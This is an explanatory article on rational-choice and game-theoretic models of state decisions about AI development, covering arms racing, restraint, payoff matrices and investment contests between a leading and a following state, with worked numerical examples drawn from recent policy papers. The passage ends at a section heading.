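# Rational choice models of state decisions about AI: investment, arms racing and cooperation

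## What a rational choice model of a state's AI policy contains

Rational choice models of state decisions about AI treat a government as a decision maker that ranks the possible results of its AI policy, forms a view of what rival governments will do, and picks the policy it expects to turn out best. Economists and political scientists developed the method to study wars, tariffs and nuclear arsenals, and researchers have applied it to AI over roughly the past decade. Most of the AI models have two states, a leader with more capable AI and a follower. The pair usually represents the United States and China. The mathematics comes from game theory, which Kydd describes in *International Relations Theory* as the part of rational choice theory that deals with situations where what each player wants to do depends partly on what it thinks the others will do.

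The models are meant to explain three decisions. The first is how fast to develop AI. A state may race, which means developing AI as fast as is feasible and accepting some loss of safety, or it may show restraint, which means going more slowly than it could, or pausing, to lower risk. The second is how much to disclose about its systems' capabilities and how it intends to use them. The third is whether to accept restraint as part of an agreement. This is a bigger step than going slowly for a while, because the state gives up the freedom to speed up when that suits it. The outcome of each decision depends partly on how other states respond. For example, publishing a test result may calm one rival and frighten another into racing.

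### The parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that scores every combination of strategies. A model of state policy must also specify what the players believe, the order in which they move, and which notion of equilibrium (roughly, a stable set of choices) the modeller uses to predict the outcome.

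In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, present a nearly minimal model. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose either to hold back, developing AGI at a baseline pace, or to race, developing it at an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. If either country races, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the danger of catastrophe. A country that holds back while its rival races still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

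Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 4, c is 1 and x is 0.3. A state that races against a restrained rival expects a payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2, and the restrained rival expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 4.8. The same calculation gives the payoffs for the other combinations in the table.

If nothing in the game depends on chance, payoff numbers only rank a player's outcomes, so payoffs of 100 and 99 mean the same as payoffs of 2 and 1. When the game involves probabilities, as it does here, the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter, and the modeller has to justify them. Payoffs cannot be compared between players in either case. If the leader and the follower each receive a payoff of 7, that does not mean they are equally well off.

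A modeler can get the list of actions wrong as easily as the payoffs. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage; if both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but be otherwise no worse off; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The author concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis remarks that omitting the fourth outcome, in which neither side builds, strongly biased the analysis. A paper on AI strategy that compares only "we get there first" with "they get there first" also omits the outcome in which neither side gets there.

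A state's beliefs cover both the facts, such as how dangerous fast development is, and its rival, including what the rival wants and what it expects the state to do. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information, which keeps the algebra simple and leaves out private information, meaning what one state knows and its rival does not. They also have the countries move simultaneously, which in game theory means that each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Two governments that choose a year apart still move simultaneously if the second has not learned what the first chose.

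### What "rational" means

"Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Kydd uses it to mean that states judge an action by its consequences rather than by whether it is appropriate. A rational state takes the available action that it expects, given its beliefs, to serve its aims best. A government can be equally rational in pursuing safety, wealth, prestige or conquest. Its beliefs can also be false. A state that races because it wrongly thinks its rival is six months from a decisive AI system is still acting rationally.

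Kydd calls the assumption "clearly false" as a description of how governments behave. He keeps it because it may be close enough to the truth in some settings and because it yields coherent theories. This is a fair defence, but the modeller still has to show that a given AI decision is one of those settings. Evidence that governments often blunder is a much bigger problem for using rational choice theory to predict what states will do than for using it to advise them.

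Models that make this simplification often also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Kydd does not count this among his core assumptions, and some scholars in his tradition treat the national leader, rather than the country, as the player.

### Solving a game

The table shows two games with the same actions. In each pair of numbers, the leader's payoff comes first. The games differ only in what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back, which is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the stag hunt.

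| Leader | Follower | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Restraint | Racing | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Racing | Restraint | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Racing | Racing | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A **dominant strategy** gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the follower holds back, the leader gets 3 from racing and 2 from restraint. If the follower races, the leader gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. The leader therefore races. The follower reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by holding back. A state needs to know only its own payoffs to make this choice, so better intelligence about its rival or a friendlier tone would not change it.

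The stag hunt has no dominant strategy, because restraint is the better reply to restraint (2 against 1) and racing is the better reply to racing (1 against 0). Modellers analyse such games using the **Nash equilibrium**, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash defined it in 1950. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) offers an "announcement test" for it: if all the players announced their strategies at once, would anyone want to reconsider? Mutual restraint and mutual racing both pass this test in the stag hunt, but only mutual racing passes in the prisoner's dilemma. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random, as a tax inspector does when picking whom to audit.

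When there are two equilibria, which one comes about depends on what each state believes the other will do. Suppose the leader thinks the follower will hold back with probability p. Restraint then brings the leader 2p on average, while racing brings 1 for certain, so it holds back only if p is above one half. Two states that both like mutual restraint best can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

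**Backward induction** solves games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. In Turocy and von Stengel's definition (*Game Theory*, 2003), the analyst first finds the best choice at the last move, takes that choice as given, and works back to the start. In a version of the stag hunt with the same payoffs, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move. The follower does best to race if the leader has raced (1 against 0) and to hold back if the leader has held back (2 against 1). The leader foresees both replies and holds back, because holding back yields 2 and racing yields 1.

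The bad equilibrium has gone because it depended on an empty threat. The follower could announce that it will race whatever the leader does. If the leader believed this, it would race too, and neither would regret its strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the leader held back, the follower would do worse by racing. Modellers call a threat or promise credible if the state would want to carry it out when the time came, and backward induction discards those that are not. This result depends on the follower seeing the leader's move. If it cannot, the two states are back in the simultaneous game, where mutual racing is possible again.

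People do not always behave as these concepts predict. The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at RAND in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Players in that experiment and in many since have often managed some cooperation. Holt and Roth conclude only that cooperation which is not an equilibrium is unstable and hard to maintain. That is still a problem for a treaty meant to last decades.

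### Nobody to enforce a promise

Two firms in a well-ordered country can sign a contract that a court will enforce even if one of them later wants to break it. States have no such court above them. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common authority "anarchy", which doesn't imply chaos. Kydd argues that states will therefore agree only to what they want to do anyway or what they can enforce on each other by threatening punishment. Holt and Roth reach the same conclusion mathematically. Without outside enforcement, the agreements that last are equilibria, which each party keeps out of self-interest as long as the other does. A pact of mutual restraint between two states with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is not an equilibrium. To be useful, the pact has to change something in the game, such as the payoffs, what each side can see, or the number of times they meet.

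Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely support the present order cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to support it in the future.

Kydd lists five explanations for why rational states might reach an outcome that leaves both worse off than they could have been. There may be no compromise available, or the states may value it too little, as might happen if they saw second place in AI as worthless. They may hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. Power may be about to shift, so that the declining side prefers a fight now to concessions later. Many writers call this the commitment problem, though Kydd thinks the inability to commit underlies all five explanations. Cheating may be hard to monitor. Finally, a government may care too little about the future for the threat of later punishment to deter it.

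### The security dilemma and arms control

Anarchy can turn purely defensive aims into a contest. In Jervis's standard account of this security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

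States make the security dilemma worse when they misread each other. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's objections as proof of hostility. The opposite error is to conciliate a state bent on expansion, as British leaders did in the 1930s because they thought Germany was insecure and did not want to provoke it. A modeller therefore cannot assume that the rival wants only to be safe. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

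If two enemies can both lose from the way they arm, they have something to bargain about. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on this idea. They defined arms control by its recognition of a common interest and of possible "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Jervis recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the idea was far from obvious at the time. Most people concerned with disarmament in the 1950s saw it as an alternative to military policy. Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as part of military policy, and their main example was surprise attack. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side may attack out of fear that the other is about to, even though both prefer peace. Each side therefore gains when the other's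 forces become harder to destroy.

Arms control in this sense need not mean fewer arms, and Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* leaves open whether the level of armament would fall. Applied to AI, the definition covers many arrangements short of a halt, such as two states sharing methods for testing dangerous systems while they continue to compete. However, the idea may not apply widely. Jervis observed that good military policy and good arms control often diverge when one side is highly aggressive, and he credited the great progress of the Gorbachev years more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever bargaining.

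### Where AI differs from the weapons behind the theory

Unlike a nuclear warhead, which chiefly endangers the country it is aimed at, advanced AI may also harm the country that builds it, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues represent this harm by subtracting the same amount, c, from both countries' payoffs when only one of them races. A state therefore has a reason for caution that is independent of its rival's threats. But in their model, a state that holds back while its rival races still loses c, so restraint by one state alone does not make it any safer.

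Private firms build most of the leading AI systems, but Abraham and colleagues assume that these firms develop AI at the pace their government chooses. This assumption is convenient and open to question.

Progress in AI is also hard to see. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors thorough enough to tell them apart would see a state's military and commercial secrets. So AI does poorly on Jervis's second condition, and the leader's move in the example above would be hard to make "in full view".

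How much this matters is disputed, even within that volume. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger, because competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. In a model, Kreps's concern would enter through states' beliefs and Brundage's through the cost c. Karl Mueller adds that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were technically impossible. This is another reason for a model to specify what states believe separately from what is true.

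### The order of the questions

A modeller has to take the following questions roughly in this order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How does each state value the four combinations of racing and restraint, and which game do those values produce?
2. When speed and safety are matters of degree, how much does each state spend, and how much safety does it give up?
3. What does each state know that its rival does not, and what should it disclose?
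4. When will a rival believe a promise of restraint?
5. What changes if the states choose again and again, with the danger building up as they go?
6. How soon must inspectors catch a breakout, that is, a secret advance by a state that has agreed to restraint?
7. What will a state do if its rival is about to pull ahead for good?
8. Which results survive once firms, domestic factions and other countries join the game?
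9. Do real people and real governments choose as the model predicts?

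## Setting the payoffs: which game are the states playing?

People who say that states must race toward advanced AI are making a claim about payoffs. Each state ranks four outcomes: racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and holding back alone while the rival races. Which game it is in depends on whether it prefers racing to restraint when the rival holds back, and whether it does when the rival races. If the answer is yes in both cases, and both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If one answer changes, the advice to the government also changes, sometimes to its opposite.

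### When racing pays

Abraham and colleagues built their one-shot model to find where the line falls. As before, the first state to reach AGI gets A and the other B, x is a restrained state's chance of beating a racing rival, and both lose c if either races. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A state's expected payoffs are therefore:

- mutual restraint: 0.5A + 0.5B
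- racing alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- mutual racing: 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- holding back alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c

Racing against a restrained rival lifts a state's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Racing therefore pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Racing raises a state's chance of coming first by 0.2, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so the advantage is worth 1.6. If c is 1, a state gets 6.6 by racing alone, 6 from mutual restraint, 5 from mutual racing and 3.4 by holding back alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, mutual restraint still gives 6, but racing alone gives 4.6, mutual racing 3 and holding back alone 1.4. Neither state now wants to race if its rival holds back, so the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

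The cost c is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity. A 10% chance of a disaster of severity 10 gives a c of 1, and a 10% chance of one of severity 30 gives a c of 3. Two governments that agree on the probability can therefore still be in different games if they disagree about the severity.

Other parameters also affect which game the states are playing. If c stays at 1 and B rises from 2 to 6, the value of racing drops to 0.8 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, although neither government has become more worried about safety. B is what the slower state gains from adopting AGI that its rival developed, so it depends partly on how freely the winner shares. Racing is also worth less when speed has little effect on who wins. With B at 2 and x at 0.45, it is worth only 0.4. If coming second were better than coming first, as it might be for a state that can copy cheaply,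 neither state in this model would race.

In both versions of the example, a state that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer makes ruin no more likely and no worse, so the state loses c whether or not it joins, and it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 1.6, by joining. The gain would be the same if c were 1,000, so each state would rather join a ruinous race than stay out of it.

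### A second racer that adds to the danger

Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change. To show how much depends on it, we can subtract a further cost d from both payoffs when both states race. A state then races only if (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is still 1.6, exceeds c when the rival holds back and d when the rival races. The table gives one state's payoffs.

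| The state | Its rival | c = 1, d = 0 | c = 3, d = 0 | c = 1, d = 2 | c = 3, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Restraint dominant |

When c is 1 and d is 2, the states are playing chicken. Each prefers to race if the other holds back (a payoff of 6.6 rather than 6) and to hold back if the other races (3.4 rather than 3). In two of the equilibria, one state races and the other holds back. In the third, each state chooses randomly and races with probability 0.6, so both race 36% of the time.

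In chicken, a leader that moves first in full view does best to race, because the follower will back down, whereas in the stag hunt it did best to hold back. A threat to answer racing with racing is not credible here either, because carrying it out would leave the follower 0.4 worse off. If c is 3 and d is 2, each state does best to show restraint whatever its rival does, so the states do not need a treaty.

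Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI. They are right given their payoffs, because without d the game can arise only if c is negative, so that dangerous development benefits everyone. Whether chicken is unrealistic in practice depends on d, and so partly on what happens after somebody wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, assumes that the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) can defeat or prevent any later one. In that case, only the safety of the winner's AI matters, and a second racer's system adds no danger. In the comments, the author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraint could become the best policy regardless of what the rival does. A second racer may also add danger before anyone wins, by cutting the time for safety work or by bringing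 two nuclear powers closer to war.

### When one state is ahead

The two states in the RAND model are identical, so neither leads. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a leader and a follower. Most of its seven authors are philosophers, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In their model, each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make its development as safe as possible.

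Four quantities set the payoffs. The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, and Roussel and colleagues let it exceed 1 because extinction could be worse than any victory is good. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less reliably the leader wins. A safe win scores 1, a safe loss scores 1 − W, and a catastrophe scores −C for both states.

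Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that the winner's system escapes control if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. They base the 15% on expert surveys. They note that median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave outcomes of this severity at least a 10% chance. The surveys covered advanced AI in general, so they do not isolate how much racing adds to the risk.

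Racing also speeds up a state's progress, which against a pausing rival is equivalent to an extra 0.15 of capability. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)). Suppose the gap is 0.2, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 2. If both pause, the leader wins 88% of the time. If only the follower races, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21, so it races.

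The leader can foresee this and still pauses, because it expects 0.51 from pausing and only 0.45 from racing too. Racing would restore its 88% chance of winning but also raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%, because the likely winner would then be taking the risk too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. Their other three situations are Preemption, where both race; Trust, which is a stag hunt; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. Their formulas, with σ and W as above, give the following results.

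| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal capabilities | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Stag hunt | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Preemption covers a wider range of cases than the prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower races whatever the leader does, so reassuring the leader would achieve nothing. The outcome depends on how dangerous the follower thinks the race is. With this lead, the follower pauses alongside the leader only once C passes about 3.6. That threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller, falling to about 2.2 when W is 0.7. It is also lower when there is more uncertainty. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold falls to about 1.6, and both states would pause at a C of 2.

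The encouraging results depend on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. A pausing state can still win the race, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. If that system also carried some risk, the leader would have less reason to pause. Roussel and colleagues also present σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas some state always builds it. Their σ is closer to the reverse of decisiveness, since a small lead raises the chance of winning less when σ is higher. To allow for the possibility that nobody succeeds, the model would need a separate payoff for that outcome.

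### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the case for racing in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so a state that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He thought any government that recognized the technology's dangers would also recognize this advantage, and that a treaty would be unstable because states would be too tempted to break out of it. In the model's terms, A − B is enormous and x is close to zero. Aschenbrenner also thought racing could improve safety, since a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to get the technology under control.

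Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, which can protect a country that never fires them because it could fire back. With AGI, he argued, building and firing "are the same action", so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He thought the chance of doom would have to be well above 50% before restraint made sense. Others have argued more simply that if one country pauses, the other gains the lead. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which noted that soon after the call for a ban, the head of Alibaba announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment.

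*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents, and then criticizes, a technical argument on this side. Researchers may need powerful AI systems to learn how to make such systems safe, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, going slowly would also slow down safety research, and restraint would improve safety less than it seems to. This argument implies a lower c without denying that the technology is dangerous.

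### The case against

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the argument for racing using its own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival would then, they argue, have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The racing state could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, in which case there would be no race to win; or could not see the project, which would be hard to hide at that size; or thought it was winning, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

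There are two more dangers even if no war breaks out. Losing control of a system that could overpower every military would be catastrophic, and such a system would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which makes it harder to control. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

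The three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are real reasons to raise c. But it does not follow, as they claim, that a "non-negligible" chance of such harm is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the worked example above, a c of 1 is far from negligible and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The assumption of a decisive advantage also raises the prize along with the danger. If it increased A − B from 8 to 20, racing would be worth 4, and even a c of 3 would no longer deter it. Katzke and Futerman show that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should be more afraid than most racers admit, but they have not shown that the danger grows faster than the prize.

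They concede that a rational state might build superintelligence even if it could end humanity. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The decision changes if the chance that China will build drops below 10%. It can also change if the US government thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and trusts China to keep control of its system.

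People have ranked those outcomes both ways. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might vaporise the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite ranking. A modeller has to pick one without guidance from game theory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the stag hunt by changing the payoffs in stages. They start with the payoffs as they think racers see them, which are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that a race brings several separate risks of catastrophe. Some of these, such as preventive war or misuse by whoever controls the AI, would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do what its developers intend. They therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1. They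 also question whether the winner could dominate the loser, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres and a small lead may not matter much, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because they argue that cooperation would reduce the risks and bring benefits of its own.

They ask readers to take only the order of these numbers seriously. The longest part of their argument then has the least effect, because cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Cutting the payoff for racing alone to 3 makes it tie with mutual restraint. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 produces a stag hunt, and would have done so without either cut. The conclusion therefore rests on the claim that cooperation would work well enough to be better for a state than having a lead, which someone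 like Aschenbrenner denies. The argument about catastrophe would have mattered more if they had also subtracted its harm from the payoff for racing alone, as Abraham and colleagues do with c.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a cleaner way of locating the disagreement. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone has a chance q of doom, which costs D, and otherwise wins G. It therefore expects (1 − q)G − qD, which is positive only when

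q < G/(G + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that chance of doom and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50%, roughly where Ash put it, for someone who thinks doom is as bad as victory is good. It falls to 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, although neither decides for a state.

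The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because it compares racing with restraint when the rival is holding back. In this model, a rival that holds back has no superintelligence with which to dominate the other state. Ash's fear of a secret rival project affects how much trust a stag hunt requires, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, the loser's payoff does matter, because somebody always reaches AGI there, even under mutual restraint.

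One reader of the essay objected that the prize might be larger than the loss from doom. Superintelligence might let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely, which would push the crossover above 50%. The author replied that government leaders are not thinking about life extension. The reader answered that they will start to at about the time they take extinction seriously, since both follow from believing in superintelligence.

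### Whether the rival is racing

Critics who see a stag hunt need to know what the rival is doing, so they have looked for evidence about China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened limits on advanced chip sales to China. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance.

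This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what China says and does in public, and a secret project would leave much the same public record. It is also not wholly independent of the other arguments on this side, since Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here. Still, it counts against the claim that China is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival were sure to race whatever the state did. They think this case is unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to start racing.

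Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. They write that he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, that it could then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses, and that it would want such rules. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants them. A later administration might, but the other two doubts would apply to any American president.

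### Perceived risk and true risk

Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so whether a state races depends on what it believes c to be, even though the consequences of racing depend on the true c. Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, give both states the same view of the danger, so neither model covers the case where two governments disagree about it.

In the worked example, suppose the true c is 3, which the follower knows, but the leader thinks c is 1. The leader sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The follower sees a stag hunt, in which the best reply to racing is also to race. Each gets 3 when it could have had 6. Persuading the follower of the danger doesn't help unless the leader is persuaded too. Overrating the prize does the same harm as underrating the risk, and Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from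 the technology industry, which gains from a race.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern spread among the public and reached some ministries, but it is weak evidence about the people who would decide whether to race, and most of it predates the 2025 change of US administration. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe an administration that wants global dominance in AI and resists regulation for fear of falling behind. They expect officials who have never seen a superintelligence to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

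An official who dismisses superintelligence should see little danger or prize in it, and so has little reason to race for it. The most dangerous case is a government that believes in the prize but not the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that this position is incoherent, since a machine able to defeat every army is also dangerous. They may well be right, but governments can hold incoherent beliefs for a long time, and the game they play depends on what they actually believe.

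### Payoffs that assume the conclusion

A modeller can produce any of these games by choosing suitable numbers, so readers need a way to tell whether a model's result was derived or assumed. The best place to start is the payoff comparison that determines the game. For the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, this is whether racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. If the modeller gives no independent reason for the gap between those two payoffs, the result was assumed. This applies to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's change from 3 to 5, and to a matrix that ranks racing alone highest because "whoever wins AI wins".

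The payoffs should reflect each danger in every outcome where it would arise. A risk that comes from haste should reduce the payoff for racing alone as well as for mutual racing, and if two racers are more dangerous than one, the payoff for mutual racing should be reduced further. The choice of outcomes matters too. In the RAND model, mutual restraint still ends with one country reaching AGI, so restraint can make the race safer but cannot stop it. A supporter of a ban would say the model leaves out the most important outcome, in which no country builds AGI.

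Katzke and Futerman describe a stag hunt in their text, but their payoff matrix, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff first, shows a different game. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 0. Cooperating would then be best whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma about trust. The 2 and the 0 have to be swapped to produce a stag hunt.

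A verdict that survives all this still needs to be tested across the range of inputs that informed people consider plausible. With the formula G/(G + D), the crossover is a 50% chance of doom for someone who thinks doom as bad as victory is good, and 5% for someone who thinks it nineteen times as bad. Serious estimates of the chance of doom fall on both sides of most points in between. Two governments can use such a model to find out what they disagree about, but it can't show that they must race.

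The choices available to states can also determine a model's result. Every model in this section has states choose between two speeds, and Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that governments make coarse decisions. They also suspect that a third option, continuing to develop superintelligence but putting more effort into safety, would be the rational choice under some narrow conditions.

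## Modelling how much to spend and how much safety to give up

Governments usually choose a point between racing and restraint when they set budgets, allocate chips to projects and decide how many months to test a system before anyone uses it. A modeller can represent these decisions by letting each state choose an amount, which it raises until the gain from one more unit only equals what the state gives up to get it. The state gives up money in the simplest models and safety in most of the AI models.

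### Investment as a contest

Suppose the leader spends x and the follower spends y in pursuit of a prize worth V. The prize is the first-mover advantage, which in the RAND model was A − B. The leader's chance of winning is

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

and the follower has the remaining chance. Economists call a formula of this kind a contest success function. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, compares it to a production function: a factory turns inputs into goods, and a contestant turns arms into a probability of winning. The exponent m measures decisiveness. A state that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of 2 to 1 when m is 1 and 4 to 1 when m is 2.

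Each state's expected payoff is V times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. When both spend x, one more unit raises a state's chance of winning by m/(4x), which is worth mV/(4x). The state stops where this equals the one unit it costs, so in the symmetric equilibrium each spends

x = mV/4.

With V at 100 and m at 1, each state spends 25 and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. With m at 2, each spends 50 and expects a net gain of 0. The odds are even in both cases, so the extra spending improves neither state's chances. If they agreed to spend 1 each, both would expect 49. But with m at 2, a state that broke the agreement and spent 5 would win 96% of the time.

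The formula fails when m is above 2, because each state would then have to pay more than 50 for an even chance at 100. Instead, the states choose their spending at random, still averaging 50 each. In the extreme case, the bigger spender always wins and the loser gets no money back. Economists call this an all-pay contest, and *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) applies it to AGI. There has been no earlier race to AGI from which to estimate m. Someone who believes that a lead of a few months would decide the outcome is in effect assuming that m is very high.

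An older model has no prize in it at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races between the world wars with a pair of equations:

- change in x = ky − ax + g
- change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l are how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b are how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g and h are standing grievances. Suppose a and b are 1, and g and h are 10. If k and l are 0.5, both states settle at an arms level of 20, where the reaction and the grievance exactly offset the restraint from cost. If k and l are 1.5, each state's reaction exceeds that restraint and both arsenals grow without limit.

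Richardson said his equations showed what people would do if they did not stop to think. His states follow a rule of reaction that does not represent what they want the arms for, and they always respond to more arms with more arms. In the contest, a state may respond to a rival's higher spending by spending less. With m at 1, its best reply to a rival that spends y is √(100y) − y, so it spends 25 against 25, 16 against 64, and nothing against 100, when the prize is no longer worth pursuing. Richardson's equations may well fit a spending record better than the contest does, but a government cannot use them to predict how its rival's reaction would change if the prize changed.

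The contest treats spending as pure waste, which describes AI poorly because data centres earn money whoever wins. If each unit of spending returned 0.4 in ordinary commerce, its net cost would be 0.6 and each state in the first example would spend about 42 instead of 25. The contest also leaves out danger, so two states that double their spending lose only money.

### Trading safety for speed

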